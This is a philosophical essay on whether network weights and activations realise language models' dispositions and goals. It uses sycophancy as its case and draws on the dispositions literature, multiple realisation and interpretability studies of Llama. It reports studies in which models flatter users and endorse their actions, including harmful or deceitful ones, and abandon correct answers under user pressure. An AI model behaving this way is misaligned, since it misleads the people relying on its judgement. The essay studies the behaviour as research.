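# Do the internal states of neural networks realise their behavioural dispositions?

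## Dispositions, realisation and the parts of a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and produce more text. No programmer writes in their tendencies by hand, but a model may still tend to decline certain requests, flatter users or work towards a target over many steps. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. They say that a pattern of firing neurons *realises* pain if it makes it the case that an animal is in pain. We can ask whether something in a network's weights or moment-to-moment computation realises its dispositions in the same sense, and whether anything there realises a goal behind them.

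Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, is one example of a behavioural disposition. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions far more often. According to The Decoder, in the version later published in *Science*, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the least agreeable model's rate was 38 percentage points higher. When the prompts described harmful conduct, some of it deceitful or illegal, the models still endorsed it 47% of the time, Stanford University (2026) reported. On factual questions, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from seven families agreed with users who simply stated a wrong answer at an average rate of 63.7%.

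So the tendency is there. Whether anything inside the model realises it depends on what a disposition is and on what realising one involves.

### A glass in a cupboard

A glass in a cupboard is fragile even when nothing is striking it. Its fragility is a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. For the glass, being struck is the triggering condition and breaking is the manifestation. The obvious definition of a disposition is conditional: an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

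The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the cases that challenge this definition. If the glass were packed in foam, it would survive a blow, yet it still seems fragile. Philosophers say that the foam masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near somebody who hates the noise it makes and tears it up on hearing it. A dead wire may sit next to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor comes near, so the wire would conduct if touched by a conductor, even though it is now dead.

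David Lewis's 1997 revision of the simple definition requires the object to have some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. This handles the wire, though probably not the packed glass. Under the simple definition, a chatbot's tendency to agree is a fact about what it would write, while under Lewis's it is also a fact about something in the model that would help cause it to agree.

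That something is the causal basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defined it in 1982 as the property that, together with the trigger, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. In a glass it is some feature of the microstructure. They added a clause for dispositions that show themselves only with some probability, where the basis need only suffice for the relevant chance. Language models usually need that clause, because the program that runs them typically picks each word by a weighted lottery. (Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition simply is its causal basis or is the further property of having some basis or other.)

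The word "fragile" doesn't specify what kind of stress causes the breaking, such as shaking or twisting. "Sycophantic" also leaves out its trigger, and there the omission matters a great deal because different wordings can shift a model's agreement in opposite directions. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models in several wordings. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?" lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average, with 35 models significantly less agreeable and 8 significantly more. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell 28 points with the "right?" wording and rose 48 points with the "I've settled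 on" wording.

Both wordings indicate what the user would like to hear. Before asking what realises a tendency to agree, we therefore have to specify which tendency we mean and what triggers it.

### Pain in an octopus

The modern discussion of realisation grew out of a dispute about pain. In the 1950s, mind–brain identity theorists held that pain is a brain state in the way that water is H2O. Functionalists answered that a state is pain because of its functional role, its pattern of causes and effects. Bodily damage causes the state, which in turn causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, and crying out. Whatever internal state plays that role in a given creature is the realiser of pain in that creature. Similarly, anything that takes in live mice and yields caught ones is a mousetrap. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, functionalism alone leaves open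 how or even where the functions are realised.

Hilary Putnam gave the view its best-known argument in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets it out in three lines:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can have realisers of distinct physical kinds.
2. If a kind of mental state can have realisers of distinct physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
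3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Line 1 states the thesis of multiple realisability, which Putnam defended in *The Nature of Mental States* by appealing to the variety of animals. He argued that the identity theorist must name a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam granted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly the same structure, so perhaps the physical state underlying pain did too. But identity theorists made their claim about every psychological state, so a single exception, such as hunger, would refute it. Putnam thought an exception overwhelmingly probable. This was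 a reasonable prediction about biology, but he had not examined any octopus brains to test it.

Lewis disputed line 2. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" look inconsistent until someone adds "this week" and "last week". Likewise, pain may be identical to one physical state in humans and to another in molluscs. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it keeps a separate identity for each kind of creature and gives up the single general identity that Putnam was attacking.

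Putnam proposed instead to describe the organism by a table. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output. It doesn't specify what the states are made of. Each state is whatever occupies its place in the table, which could be neurons or electronics.

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended the point from pain to every science above physics. He argued that reducing a law of the form "S1 situations bring about S2 situations" to physics requires a physical law, "P1 situations bring about P2 situations", and two bridge laws that tie S1 to P1 and S2 to P2. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that, roughly, bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be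 an enormous list joined by "or", and no law of physics is specifically about the things on that list.

Fodor held that every monetary exchange is a physical event, a claim he called token physicalism, but that *kinds* of exchange do not match kinds of physical event. He expected the same of psychology, partly because an automaton might fit psychological descriptions without having neurons. That possibility left the old ideal of a unified science "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation".

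*Multiple realisability* requires only that different realisers could exist, which is enough to rule out a strict identity, but *multiple realisation* has to be shown by finding actual cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which humans have in virtue of the hippocampus, bees have in virtue of structures called mushroom bodies, and silicon implants might one day supply. Critics have challenged many of the alleged actual cases.

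*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) draws a distinction that matters for software. It uses "medium flexibility" for functions that can run in different materials, and reserves "multiple realizability" for functions that a system can perform by using the same material in different ways. Two networks with different weights but the same dispositions, running on identical chips, would be an example of multiple realizability.

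One system might even realise the same disposition in different ways. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that multiple realisability "might well begin at home", with a single mental state having radically different neural realisers in one person at one moment of life. He stressed that nobody knew whether this was true of brains, but people can look for multiple realisers inside a neural network.

### From a prompt to the next word

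A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

h(next) = h + update

The running total h at a given token is called the residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The rest comes from components that work on each token separately.

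Training fixes the weights, which determine how every layer computes its update and are the same for every prompt. The activations, which include h at every layer, are the numbers the network computes for one particular input. We can therefore look for a realiser in at least two places, the lasting weights and the momentary activations.

A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers call the arrow a direction when a trait or concept seems to vary along it. The dot product h · d, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation h extends along a direction d of unit length. Adding a multiple of d to h moves the activation along that direction.

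The last step uses directions too. After the final layer the network compares h at the last token with one direction for each token in its vocabulary, a step called unembedding, and gets a score z for each. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

If there were only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. So "the model agrees with the user" means that including the user's opinion in the prompt makes tokens that begin an agreeing answer more probable.

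Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave Llama multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. When they applied the unembedding at each layer, the four options stayed near 25% each up to layer 16, after which the probability of the user's wrong answer rose sharply. The opinion had reached the last token before then, since replacing that token's activations with those from a run without the opinion began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. A small set of attention heads carried the opinion to the last token, and switching them off removed most of the agreement while barely reducing accuracy on questions asked without an opinion.

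Those heads are a good candidate for part of a causal basis. But when the user named no answer and only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible, pushing down the model's original answer and promoting another. If giving way to the user is one disposition, this model seems to have two bases for it in the same weights at the same time, much as Horgan imagined for the brain. If each trigger defines a separate disposition, there are two dispositions, each with one basis. The experiment can't settle which description is right, because they differ only in how they count dispositions.

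Researchers could not have learned this from the model's answers alone. In a control run, Chen and colleagues stated no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B. The model's answer also moved to B, just as it did when a user wrongly insisted on B. But in the control, replacing the last token's activations made almost no difference until layer 17, so the model had reached the same answer through a different internal process.

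Putnam had made the general point against philosophers who said that pain is only a disposition to behave. If two animals have all their motor nerves cut, and only one also has its pain fibres cut, neither will do anything, whatever happens to it, but the one with intact pain fibres can still feel pain. He also imagined "super-spartans", as Anderson recounts, who feel pain and never show it. Putnam still treated behaviour as evidence. He wrote that similar behaviour was some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

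For a language model the gap is narrower in one respect, because enough trials will show whether the model tends to agree under a given trigger. Those trials do not show what produces the agreement, or whether it comes from anything like an aim of pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models frequently shifted towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user was the one who believed it, and that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. This behaviour would be odd for a system intent on pleasing its user, but expected of one that gives weight to whatever its context asserts. Both explanations could be partly true. A tester who used only prompts in which the user voices the opinion would have seen the same agreement under either explanation.

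## What it takes for one state to realise another

The attention heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama help to produce its agreement with users. Whether they also realise its tendency to agree depends on what realisation is. Most philosophers agree that it isn't ordinary causation, because when firing neurons realise pain, the firing doesn't come before the pain. They disagree about what kinds of things can realise or be realised, and about what a realiser has to do.

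### Filling a role

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis defined a mental state as the state that fills a certain causal role. If the firing of certain nerve fibres fills the role of pain in humans, then pain in humans is the firing of those fibres. The role only picks out the state, as "the treasurer" picks out whoever keeps a club's accounts. Many other functionalists say that pain is the second-order state of having some state that fills the role. On their view, the state that fills the role realises pain but is not identical to it.

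To apply either version to a network, we have to specify the role before looking for a state that fills it. For deference to a stated opinion, the role might be to arise when the user names an answer and to make the tokens for that answer more probable. Llama's activations at the last token fit this description at about layer 12 and at almost every later layer, because each layer passes the opinion on to the next. A role that mentions only a prompt and a reply will have too many fillers to tell us much. Functionalists avoid this problem for pain by including its connections to beliefs and desires in its role. A role for a network state would similarly need to specify how the state interacts with others, such as whatever state carries the model's own answer.

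On Sydney Shoemaker's account, property X realises property Y when the conditional causal powers that come with Y are a subset of those that come with X. A conditional power is one that a thing has if it also has certain other properties. For example, a key's shape gives it the power to open a lock if the key is also stiff.

Suppose "sycophancy" covers both moving towards an answer that the user names and dropping the original answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". In Llama, different heads are responsible for the two behaviours. Having only the heads that carry the user's opinion would give the model only the first of these powers, so it could not realise sycophancy in this broad sense, though it might realise the narrower tendency to adopt a named answer. Having both sets of heads might realise the broad sense, even if the heads also did unrelated work, since a realiser can have more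 powers than the property it realises.

### The atoms in a diamond

Strictly speaking, sycophancy is a property of the whole model, not of the attention heads within it. Carl Gillett thought that philosophers had neglected this kind of case. In his example, the bonding and alignment of carbon atoms realise a diamond's hardness, though the atoms themselves aren't hard and their powers differ from the diamond's. Gillett called an account "flat" if it held that the realised property and its realiser belong to the same object, and he attributed such a view to Shoemaker and Jaegwon Kim. On his own "dimensioned" account, properties of a thing or of its parts realise a property G when the thing has the powers characteristic of G in virtue of the powers those properties contribute, but not vice versa.

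This fits how people usually explain networks. One head copies information from an earlier token, another component adjusts the total, and together they give the model a power that neither has alone.

Polger and Shapiro, in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, argued that Gillett's account contradicts itself. It concerns property instances, such as the hardness of one particular diamond, as opposed to hardness in general. They derived the contradiction from three claims:

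1. Only property instances have realisers, and at least one of them does.
2. Some things that have realisers have them in more than one way.
3. No property instance has realisers in more than one way.

Polger and Shapiro thought line 3 was trivial because an instance occurs once, so it can't occur again in a different way. They therefore rejected line 1, which they took to follow from Gillett's definition.

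In *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion*, Endicott argues that realisation can relate both properties and their instances without contradiction. He compares it to supervenience, the relation in which there can be no difference at a higher level without one at a lower level. Kim defined supervenience for properties and then used that definition to explain how particular events supervene, and nobody accuses him of contradiction. Endicott also starts with properties. On his first definition, properties of an object's parts realise a property of the whole when the powers of the parts compose or otherwise determine the powers that the property gives the whole. A second definition extends the relation to instances. Hardness in general can then have several kinds of realiser, while each diamond's hardness has its own.

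Endicott thinks "realisation" can legitimately apply to both categories because it is a technical term, which philosophers may define in whatever way proves useful, whereas "causation" comes with everyday intuitions about what can be a cause. This seems enough for Gillett to avoid the contradiction.

But Polger and Shapiro also object that Gillett calls different kinds of contribution "realisation". Grains of sand contribute to a pile in one way, the motion of a gas molecule contributes to temperature in another, and the lever and screw of a corkscrew contribute to its work in a third. If all of these are realisation, then saying that the atoms realise the diamond's hardness means only that the hardness depends on the atoms. Endicott's definitions don't answer this objection, because the phrase "otherwise determine" is just as broad.

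The complaint is important for networks because a language model's weights determine everything it does with a given prompt, apart from the random choice of each token. On a sufficiently loose compositional account, we can therefore conclude that the weights realise the model's sycophancy, or its habit of using semicolons, without running an experiment. To make an interesting claim, we would have to say which weights contribute and what each one contributes.

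Polger and Shapiro propose that a property has a realiser when some concrete thing plays the functional role characteristic of that property. "C realises pain" can mean that C has the features distinctive of pain or that pain is made of C, and they accept only the first reading because a property isn't made of anything. Like Lewis's view, theirs requires something that plays the role, and it treats how parts make up that thing as a separate question. Both questions seem worth asking about a network. We can look for a state that plays the role of deference, and then work out how the heads bring that state about.

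### Does fragility break the glass?

Dispositions raise a further difficulty because it isn't obvious that they ever cause anything. When a vase falls off a shelf and breaks, something about its microstructure helps to cause the breaking, but it isn't clear whether its fragility does too.

David Armstrong held that it did, because the fragility is the microstructure. When we don't know the nature of the microstructure, we describe it by its typical effects, so we have two descriptions of one property. He compared fragility to genes, which biologists first described by their role in heredity and later found to be sections of DNA.

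Prior, Pargetter and Jackson disagreed in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). They argued that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from the basis, and that the disposition itself causes nothing.

The case for distinguishing a disposition from its basis starts from the fact that one disposition can have different bases. A rubber band is elastic because of its polymer chains, while a metal rod is elastic because of its atomic lattice. If elasticity were identical to both having polymer chains and having an atomic lattice, those two would be the same property, which they are not. A disposition also has its particular basis only contingently, since a fragile glass could have had a different structure and still been fragile. The disposition must therefore be a different property from its basis, namely the second-order property of having some property that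 would cause the manifestation. Since the basis and the trigger are already enough to cause the glass to break, this second-order property does not help cause it.

Kistler observes in *The Material Mind* that both sides think the microscopic properties do all the causing. They differ only over whether the disposition is identical to those properties and so counts as a cause too. Researchers can therefore search a network for the causal basis of its deference without settling the dispute. The dispute does affect whether "it agreed because it is sycophantic" names a cause.

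Molière mocked explanations like that one through a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", its power to put people to sleep. Kistler replies that the explanation is trivial only as a general statement. If a particular person fell asleep after taking opium, something else might have caused it, and a stimulant might have kept her awake despite the opium. Attributing her sleep to the opium's power is therefore a claim that could be false, although it describes the cause only in very general terms. Similarly, a chatbot may have agreed with a user because the user was right, and it might have given the same answer if the user had expressed no opinion. Attributing the agreement to sycophancy rules this out, even though it doesn't identify which attention heads were involved.

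Kistler, following John Stuart Mill, argues that stable conditions contribute to effects as much as changes do. The current in a wire depends on its resistance, even if the resistance never changes, and a network's fixed weights help to determine every answer in the same way. Kistler is responding to Gilbert Ryle, who doubted that a lasting state could be a cause at all. If a man who has been polite for years passes the salt at dinner, then on Ryle's view we should explain why he passed it at that moment by mentioning that he noticed his neighbour looking for it. This view implies that only a network's activations, and not its weights, could cause an answer.

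Kistler himself holds that "dispositional" and "categorical" are two ways of describing properties rather than two kinds of property. He also holds that the property described need not be microscopic, and could belong to the whole person rather than to some of her neurons. If he is right, a disposition can be a real cause without being identical to any microscopic basis. Sycophancy could then be a causally effective property of a whole model, but we would still need to identify which property of the whole model it is.

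### A vial with two poisons

As a fallback, Armstrong conceded that a mental type might correspond only to an open-ended list of physical types joined by "or", but maintained that each instance would still be something physical. The rubber band's elasticity is its polymer chains and the rod's elasticity is its lattice. These are different instances, or tokens, of elasticity, so we don't have to identify chains with lattices.

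In 2021 Niall Paterson argued that moving to tokens does not help, because one token disposition can have two bases at once. He imagined a vial containing two deadly chemicals, A and B, either of which would kill a person who drank from it. The vial's poisonousness, its containing A and its containing B all play the same causal role. If states that play the same causal role are identical, the poisonousness is identical to both containing A and containing B, so containing A is identical to containing B. This is the same contradiction that arose for elasticity, but it now arises within one object at one time.

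The poisonousness does not seem to be the combination of chemicals A and B. Suppose Jones, who is immune to A, drinks from the vial and dies. If the combination killed him, each chemical should have contributed something, but A contributed nothing. Likewise, B contributes nothing when Smith, who is immune to B, drinks from the vial.

We could say instead that the poisonousness is the property of containing A *or* B. Paterson answers that anybody willing to accept "or" properties could have accepted them for elasticity in general, and would not have needed to resort to tokens.

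The remaining option is to say that the vial has two dispositions. Paterson, however, assumes that dispositions differ only in their manifestations. Several strains of the bacterium *E. coli* may make the same toxin and kill in the same way while resisting different antibiotics, so he thinks a vial of them has one deadly disposition with several bases. If dispositions can also differ in their triggers, then rubber and metal could have had two different elasticities from the start, and the retreat is again unnecessary.

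The premise about manifestations is probably the weakest part of this argument. In Parikh's experiment the manifestation was always agreement, but two wordings of the same preference moved agreement in opposite directions, and it would be odd to insist that a single tendency lay behind both. Paterson's main conclusion doesn't depend on the premise, though, because he claims only that whatever rescues identity for tokens would have rescued it for types. His vial example also gives some reason to doubt line 3 of the argument against Gillett, which Polger and Shapiro had thought trivial. They allowed in a footnote that a single pain might have different realisers over its duration, but said that an account of only such cases would be incomplete at best.

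Llama's two sets of heads are not quite like the two poisons, because different prompts activate them. A closer match would be a model in which either of two sets could carry the user's stated opinion to the last token by itself. That model would still agree with the user if one set were switched off, and a researcher who tried only that might conclude that the set had no part in the agreement.

### When a difference counts

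So far "different basis" has done a lot of work without a definition. No two brains are exactly alike, and neither are two separately trained networks. If every physical difference made for a different realiser, multiple realisation would be everywhere and would prove nothing about the identity theory. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), proposed four conditions for telling when things of types A and B are multiple realisers of one kind. In paraphrase:

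1. **Sameness:** some scientific classification or model puts the As and Bs in the same kind.
2. **Difference:** another puts them in different kinds.
3. **Relevance:** what separates them in the classification that divides them is among the things that make them alike in the one that unites them.
4. **More than individual variation:** the difference between them is distinct from the variation one finds among members of the shared kind anyway.

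The sameness and difference conditions are easy to satisfy. *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) points out that digital and analogue watches are the same sort of thing when we are telling watches from toasters, but different sorts of thing to a jeweller who has to repair them. The relevance condition is harder to grasp, and Polger and Shapiro explain it with corkscrews. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours aren't multiple realisers, because the colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. Two with handles of slightly different lengths don't qualify either, because although length is relevant to the pulling, individual corkscrews can be expected to vary in this way. A corkscrew with a single hinged lever and one with a double lever do qualify, and are what Polger and Shapiro call "differently the same", because both remove corks and they differ in the parts they use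 to do it.

Alleged cases of multiple realisation in biology often fail, either because the systems don't share a psychological kind after all or because they show only what the Brains Blog's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* calls "mere variation". In one alleged case of vision with a new realiser, experimenters rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but Levin recounts in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book* that they did worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart. Their sight was good to the extent that the cells in their auditory cortex had rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex.

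The status of the conditions is less clear than the list suggests. In an exchange about the book, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that it presented them as sufficient but treated them as necessary by rejecting any case that failed one. Shapiro replied that they were jointly sufficient and that he, at least, was prepared to call each one necessary.

Applying these conditions also takes judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects were a genuine case of multiple realisation, but their 2016 book counts them as one. Levin finds the conditions plausible but worries about how they apply to machines. Polger and Shapiro say it would beg the question to assume that a machine with a human-like psychology must have processing units relevantly different from those of a human brain. Levin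 replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard of similarity is so generous that the case starts to look like multiple realisation after all.

### The same units in another order

A very small network shows why the relevance condition is needed. It takes two numbers. One, u, measures how strongly the prompt favours the user's answer, and the other, k, measures how strongly the network's stored information favours a different one. Two hidden units, which are the components between input and output, each compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. The output y is a score for agreeing:

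y = 2 · max(0, u − k) − 1 · max(0, k − u)

Now swap the two hidden units, so that each takes its incoming and outgoing weights along to its new position.

| | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: weights on u and k | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Unit 2: weights on u and k | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Output: weights on units 1 and 2 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Hidden activations when u = 3, k = 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Output when u = 3, k = 1 | 4 | 4 |

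Compared position by position, all six weights have changed, and so have the hidden activations. The output is the same for every possible input, because the network adds up the contributions of its hidden units and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In general, for a network with one hidden layer,

y = Σ v(i) · f(w(i) · x + b(i))

where w(i) and b(i) are the incoming weights and constant of unit i, v(i) is its outgoing weight and f is the function that each unit applies. Any reordering of the units leaves y unchanged. Ten units with distinct weights can stand in 3,628,800 orders, which gives that many different lists of numbers for one function.

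The networks satisfy the sameness condition for multiple realisation if we classify them by the function they compute, but they satisfy the difference condition only if we classify them by which number stands at which position. It seems more sensible to classify networks by which units connect to which and with what weights, ignoring the labels "1" and "2", and the networks are also the same under that classification.

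Even if we grant the classification by position, the example fails on relevance. The two networks differ only in the order of their units, which doesn't affect the sum, just as the colour of the corkscrew's handle doesn't affect how it pulls corks. Weights matter to what a network computes, but both networks contain the same units with the same weights, so the weights don't distinguish them. The example also fails the fourth condition, since we should expect individual networks that compute this function to differ in the order of their units.

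A different change comes a little closer to multiple realisation. Doubling the weights entering the unit that computes max(0, u − k) and halving its outgoing weight from 2 to 1 again leaves the output the same for every input, but it changes the sizes of the weights, which do matter to the function. Aizawa has argued that cases in which one change makes up for another are genuine multiple realisation "by compensatory differences". By Polger and Shapiro's standard, this case looks more like a slightly longer handle, a difference that is relevant to the job but is not a difference in kind. Two networks that reached the same outputs by different algorithms would be much better candidates for multiple realisation.

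A probe trained to read the original network's leaning towards agreement from unit 1 would get the wrong answer from the reordered copy, where unit 2 carries that information. This failure would show only that the information had moved.

### Identity within one kind of system

Even a genuine case of multiple realisation need not defeat every identity claim. Lewis's reply to Putnam was that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Kim developed this into what he called local reduction, in which the laws that connect mental and physical states apply only to systems of a particular structure:

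Among systems with structure S, those in mental state M are exactly the ones in physical state P.

The formula for a different structure would have the same M and a different P. Kim thought that such local reductions were normal in science. Temperature is a common example. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is a related quantity for molecules bound in a lattice, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet temperature is still widely treated as a model case of reduction. Even within a single gas, many arrangements of molecules have the same mean energy, and physicists don't need a separate law for each. The same applies to reordered networks. If we define S so that order doesn't matter, one formula will cover all 3,628,800 versions.

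The usual objection is that the structures may have to be very narrow. Kim expected them to be narrower than biological species, and if brains differ enough, each structure could cover only one person at one time. A science made of such laws would hardly generalise. Kim was prepared to accept this, since he also argued that a mental kind whose realisers have different causal powers isn't a proper scientific kind. The problem seems less serious for software. A law about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cover every exact copy of its weights, although further training might require a new law.

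Narrowing the structure doesn't help when one structure has two bases for the same disposition, because Kim's formula allows only one P. If we count giving way to the user as a single disposition of Llama, we have to write "P1 or P2", which is a short version of the lists that Fodor thought would not appear in any law. It seems better to split the disposition by its trigger, so that adopting a named answer and backing down at "Are you sure?" each have their own local identity. This works because different prompts engage the two sets of heads. It wouldn't work for a model in which the same prompt engaged two sets that were each sufficient for the behaviour, just as it doesn't work for the vial, where one gulp delivers both poisons.

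## What a goal requires inside a network, and which part could supply it

Llama's sycophancy consists of two narrow tendencies with different triggers. It adopts an answer that the user names, and it backs down when asked "Are you sure?". Saying that the model *wants* to please its user is a stronger claim. Somebody who wants to please a friend will flatter her if he thinks she likes flattery and argue with her if he thinks she prefers an argument. The same want produces different behaviour depending on what the person believes. A goal therefore connects many tendencies and lets us predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tried.

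Philosophers mostly discuss goals under the heading of desire, and they disagree about how much internal structure something needs to have a desire.

### Four theories of desire

Dispositionalists hold that having a goal requires only the right pattern of dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire P if they are inclined to do whatever would probably make P true if their beliefs were true. They believe P if they are inclined to do whatever would probably get them what they desire if P and their other beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so a single tendency, such as agreeing with users, can't establish that a system has a desire. We would have to look at everything the system is disposed to do.

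Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this theory to language agents, which are programs that surround a language model with files of observations, plans and goals and repeatedly ask the model what to do next. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count this as part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, and so as evidence of a desire in Stalnaker's sense. Their standard isn't demanding, since they accept that even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it reacted to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals.

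Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has a desire if attributing that desire, together with suitable beliefs, makes good sense of its behaviour. For example, the goal of holding a party connects the Smallville agent's many conversations, which otherwise have little in common. Dennett excludes thermostats by requiring that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Two different sets of goals might explain the same behaviour equally well, which is one reason to doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively.

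Neither theory requires any particular internal structure. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models don't work this way, because they produce text that their training data did not contain. But a lookup machine with the right entries would converse exactly like somebody who wanted to please, although nothing inside it would represent pleasing anyone. Anyone who thinks that this machine wants nothing needs a theory that takes internal structure into account.

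Representationalists think a goal requires an inner state that represents the thing wanted and drives action towards it. Fodor required that such states have contents that can be true or false, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of common-sense psychology be largely true of them. The Smallville agent easily meets these conditions, since its files contain English sentences about what it wants and those sentences shape its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that its language of thought is English. A language model without such files would need to represent the goal in its weights or activations.

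Finding a representation inside a network would not be enough to show that the network has a goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the same content can belong to a belief or to a goal. A system that believes an earthquake has occurred is very different from one that aims to cause an earthquake. A probe might read "the user is pleased" from a model's activations while the model was predicting the user's reaction, describing a pleased customer in a story or trying to please the user. Only in the third case would the state be a goal. To tell these cases apart, we would have to see what the state does, for example whether it leads the model to change its wording when its usual wording has annoyed the user.

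Functionalists require a state that fills the role of desire, so whether an agent has a goal depends on how that role is specified. If the role is defined by common-sense platitudes about desire, as Lewis proposed, the Smallville agent qualifies almost by design, because its programmers built its files to work as beliefs and desires do. The agent may well fail if the role is instead defined by an empirical theory of human cognition, as psychofunctionalists propose, because its internal organisation differs greatly from ours.

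*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) applies Lewis's version to language models, arguing that they have internal states analogous to human concepts, such as honesty and risk, and that these states play the same causal roles in producing output. Even if she is right, having the concept of honesty is different from wanting to be honest, and she treats aims and desires as a more complex issue. She also answers the common objection that a program which predicts text is only a "stochastic parrot" and understands nothing. In her view, this confuses what training rewarded with the mechanism that training produced. Millière and Buckner call a similar mistake the "redescription fallacy", and add that chatbots go through further training that rewards other things, such as helpfulness. Sekatskaya's reply also seems to work against the claim that a network trained to predict the next word can't have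 any other goal, though it doesn't show that the network has one.

Some tendencies to act don't seem to involve wanting. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. By Stalnaker's definition, this man seems to have a desire for radios to be on. Chris Heathwood separates such bare dispositions from genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that one way to distinguish them is to count an agent as genuinely attracted to an action only if it became disposed to perform it by reasoning towards its basic goals. By that test, the attention heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama look more like Quinn's case, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the model first worked out what the user would enjoy.

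### Representations without a settled aim

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

One of their main cases is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers had also left a quarter of the possible openings out of the model's training, and it did equally well on games that began with them, so it had not simply memorised games. These results are good evidence that the activations carried information about the board. But the model's task was to continue lists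 of moves, and representing the board doesn't show that it was trying to win.

The best evidence of goals comes from what models do over many steps. Coding agents break large objectives into smaller ones, write and debug code across several files, run tests and revise plans that fail. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes certain things about the code and wants to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user supplies the objective, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour reflects pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them.

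The first complication seems the least serious, since an employee who adopts her employer's aim still has that aim. The last is more troubling because, if the agent's apparent goal is a collection of tendencies from different sources, there may be no single state for anything inside the network to realise.

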